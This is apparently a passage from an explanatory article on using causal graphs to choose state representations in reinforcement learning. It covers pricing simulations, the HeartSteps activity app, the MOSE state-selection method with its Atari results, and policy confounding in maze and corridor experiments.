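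Andersen and Zhao found the same pattern in a more detailed simulation. Ships leave every week, and the company sets a price for each ship two weeks ahead and updates it a week later. In one scenario, customers and staff both look at the updated price for the previous ship, so that price influences both the next price and the bookings. A standard algorithm learned from 100,000 simulated records of 500 weeks each. Compared with the staff's own pricing, revenue changed as follows:

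| Strength of the bargain effect | State without the previous updated price | State with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.30% | +10.06% |
| 2 | −15.03% | +25.69% |
| 4 | −15.45% | +61.95% |

Violating a condition sometimes does less harm than this. When hidden demand carried over from week to week, no state smaller than the full history met the conditions, but the learned policy beat the staff by 4.4% when the carry-over was weak and by 0.05% when it was strong. When staff heard rumours of competitors' prices that were never recorded, no choice of state could have fixed the problem, and the result ranged from a gain of 9.7% to a loss of 3.4%.

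Adding a variable to the state can also do harm. In another example from Andersen and Zhao, port congestion affects both the price and the ship's capacity, while the market trend affects both capacity and bookings. Neither congestion nor the trend is recorded. Capacity is a collider between them, so including it in the state opens a noncausal path between price and bookings, which biases estimates of the price's effect made from old records. But capacity is also evidence about the trend, so a company that could set prices at random for a while might well want to use it when making decisions.

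### Five decisions in one day

HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to be physically active. Five times a day, it can send a suggestion such as a ten-minute walk. The reward comes once a day and is the user's commitment to being active, as measured by a survey. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, used a causal graph to decide what the app should take into account each time. Its main paths are:

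- Aₖ → Mₖ → R: the kth suggestion changes the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, which affects the day's commitment.
- Aₖ → Nₖ → E → R: the suggestion also causes an immediate reaction, perhaps annoyance, which affects the user's engagement with the app by the end of the day and so their commitment.
- Cₖ → Mₖ → R: the number of steps in the 30 minutes before the decision, the context, affects the number afterwards.

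Yesterday's engagement and commitment also affect today's. Gao and colleagues expect suggestions to help through M but harm through E, because people tire of an app that interrupts them too often.

Before the kth decision, a sufficient state consists of yesterday's engagement and commitment, the current context, and the values of M and N after each of today's earlier suggestions. It can omit the earlier suggestions themselves because each one affects commitment only through its own two mediators, which the state already includes. It can omit the earlier contexts for the same reason. Full mediation shortens the list of observations here because the mediators are recorded and the graph has no hidden common causes. In the actual data, however, N is missing, so the state must also include the earlier suggestions.

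The state could instead leave out the mediators and include the suggestions and contexts that produced them. Gao and colleagues prove that this is never better than using a sufficient state and, as with a single decision, is worse only if the missing values could change which action is best. Suppose half of users follow the morning suggestion, and an afternoon suggestion adds 2 to the commitment of those who ignored the first one and subtracts 1 from that of those who followed it. An app that records only that it sent the morning suggestion gains an average of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 per user by sending another. An app that also counts steps can send the second suggestion only to those who didn't walk, and gains an average of ½ × 2 = 1.

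Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated users based on 42 participants in an earlier HeartSteps trial, with 252 days per user and 100 repetitions. They compared it with four alternatives: choosing all five actions in the morning, treating each day as unrelated to the next, maximising only the steps after each suggestion, and acting at random. Their algorithm achieved the highest reward in six of seven versions of the simulation, including three that broke assumptions of the graph. Its lead was largest when suggestions reduced engagement more. In the seventh version, suggestions helped so much that sending nearly all of them was best, and two of the alternatives did about as well. Because the earlier trial had too little data on commitment, Gao and colleagues used the graph to reconstruct the reward. The simulations therefore show that the method works if the graph is roughly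 right, but they are weak evidence that the graph is right.

A further simulation compared three states. For this, Gao and colleagues added an interaction, so that the steps after earlier suggestions changed the effect of later ones. At the fifth decision of the day, the states contained:

| State | Variables at the fifth decision |
|---|---|
| Yesterday's two values, earlier suggestions, steps after them, current context | 11 |
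| Yesterday's two values, earlier suggestions, earlier contexts, current context | 11 |
| Yesterday's two values, earlier suggestions | 6 |

The algorithm earned the most reward when its state included the mediators. The other two states led to about the same reward as each other, although the smallest contains strictly less information and so has a lower maximum achievable reward. With fewer variables, the algorithm needed less data to learn a good rule, which offset the lower maximum.

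### Building the smallest state

Xu, Maasch and Gan automated the derivation of a state from a graph. Their paper, *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026), assumes a known graph without hidden common causes, in which a decision directly affects only the next step's variables and the current reward. The procedure works backwards:

1. At the last step, the state consists of the observed parents of the last reward.
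2. At the step before, keep every variable in the later state that has already appeared.
3. Add the parents of the later state's new variables and the parents of the current reward. If a parent is itself new at the later step, trace back through it to earlier variables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first decision.

For the plant with the delayed arrow, this gives {M₁, M₂} on the second morning and {M₁, M₃} on the third, as before. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting state is minimal, meaning that if any variable is removed, there is some model with the graph in which the state loses the Markov property or no longer supports the best policy.

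In experiments by Xu and colleagues, neural networks given the smallest sufficient state usually did worse than networks given all recent observations, which is the crude standard method. They generated random graphs with ten variables per step and trained the networks for 500,000 episodes in four settings, which combined delays of up to 5 or 10 steps with episodes of 25 or 30 steps. The smallest state did worse in three of the four. Networks using it seemed to overfit their early data, as their errors on new data later grew. Xu and colleagues suggest that redundant variables help a network adapt.

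Their method, MOSE, therefore starts with all recent observations and lets the network learn which ones to switch off. A second version, Causal MOSE, cannot switch off variables in the minimal state. Both beat the minimal state and the standard method in all four settings, and Causal MOSE did best. In a test with more complicated equations, the differences were small.

Xu and colleagues also tried MOSE on two Atari games, where it chose among the internal memories of an existing learning system, R2D2. After two million steps of training, the average scores were:

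| Game | R2D2 | With MOSE |
|---|---|---|
| BattleZone | 12,435 ± 1,009 | 15,640 ± 5,410 |
| Krull | 5,557 ± 889 | 7,483 ± 78 |

These are gains of 25.8% and 34.7%, but the first is well within the spread of the scores. Nobody has a causal graph for these games, so the test concerns only the learned selection, not the minimal state.

The smallest state did about as well as larger ones in the HeartSteps simulation but did badly here. The learners were very different. HeartSteps used a linear model with a few dozen coefficients and 252 days of data per user, so every extra variable made the model much harder to estimate. A graph can show which variables are enough for a best policy, but how quickly a learner finds that policy also depends on its design and the amount of data.

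### When the policy creates the correlation

A network that learns which variables to ignore may drop a necessary one. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe how this can happen even after the network has learned an optimal policy. Their main example is a maze with a green and a purple goal at the far end. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1.

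If the agent moves at random, predicting the reward requires both its location and the signal, and a state built from the graph would contain both. But an optimal agent can go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follow separate paths to the two goals. From the second step on, its location shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

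The signal still affects the reward, but it seems ignorable because, under this policy, each location occurs with just one colour. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding and define it by the difference between observing a variable and setting it. When the agent follows its usual routes, the reward at the green goal is always 1, but if someone placed the agent there, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. They prove that whenever an agent following a policy needs only some of the variables in a minimal state, policy confounding is the cause.

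In the original maze, an agent can forget the signal and still reach the right goal. Suau and colleagues tested what happens off the usual route by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. After slipping, an agent that remembers the signal can still go to the right goal, but one that goes by location alone will follow its new path to the wrong goal. They trained agents without ice using PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, and tested them with ice. Scores on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred routes.

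Experience from other routes can prevent this. DQN, an algorithm that also learns from stored experience of its earlier policies, kept performing optimally on the ice when it stored the last 100,000 steps. With only 10,000 steps stored, it got worse, because nearly all of them came from recent, similar policies. Continuing to take a random action 10% of the time solved the problem even with the smaller store. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones also worked in this maze.

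The same failure occurred in a corridor where the agent had to collect a key near the start and open a door at the far end. It learned to treat being far along the corridor as proof that it had the key, and it failed when a test started it near the door without the key. Random actions weren't enough to fix PPO here, probably because they seldom bring the agent to the door without the key.
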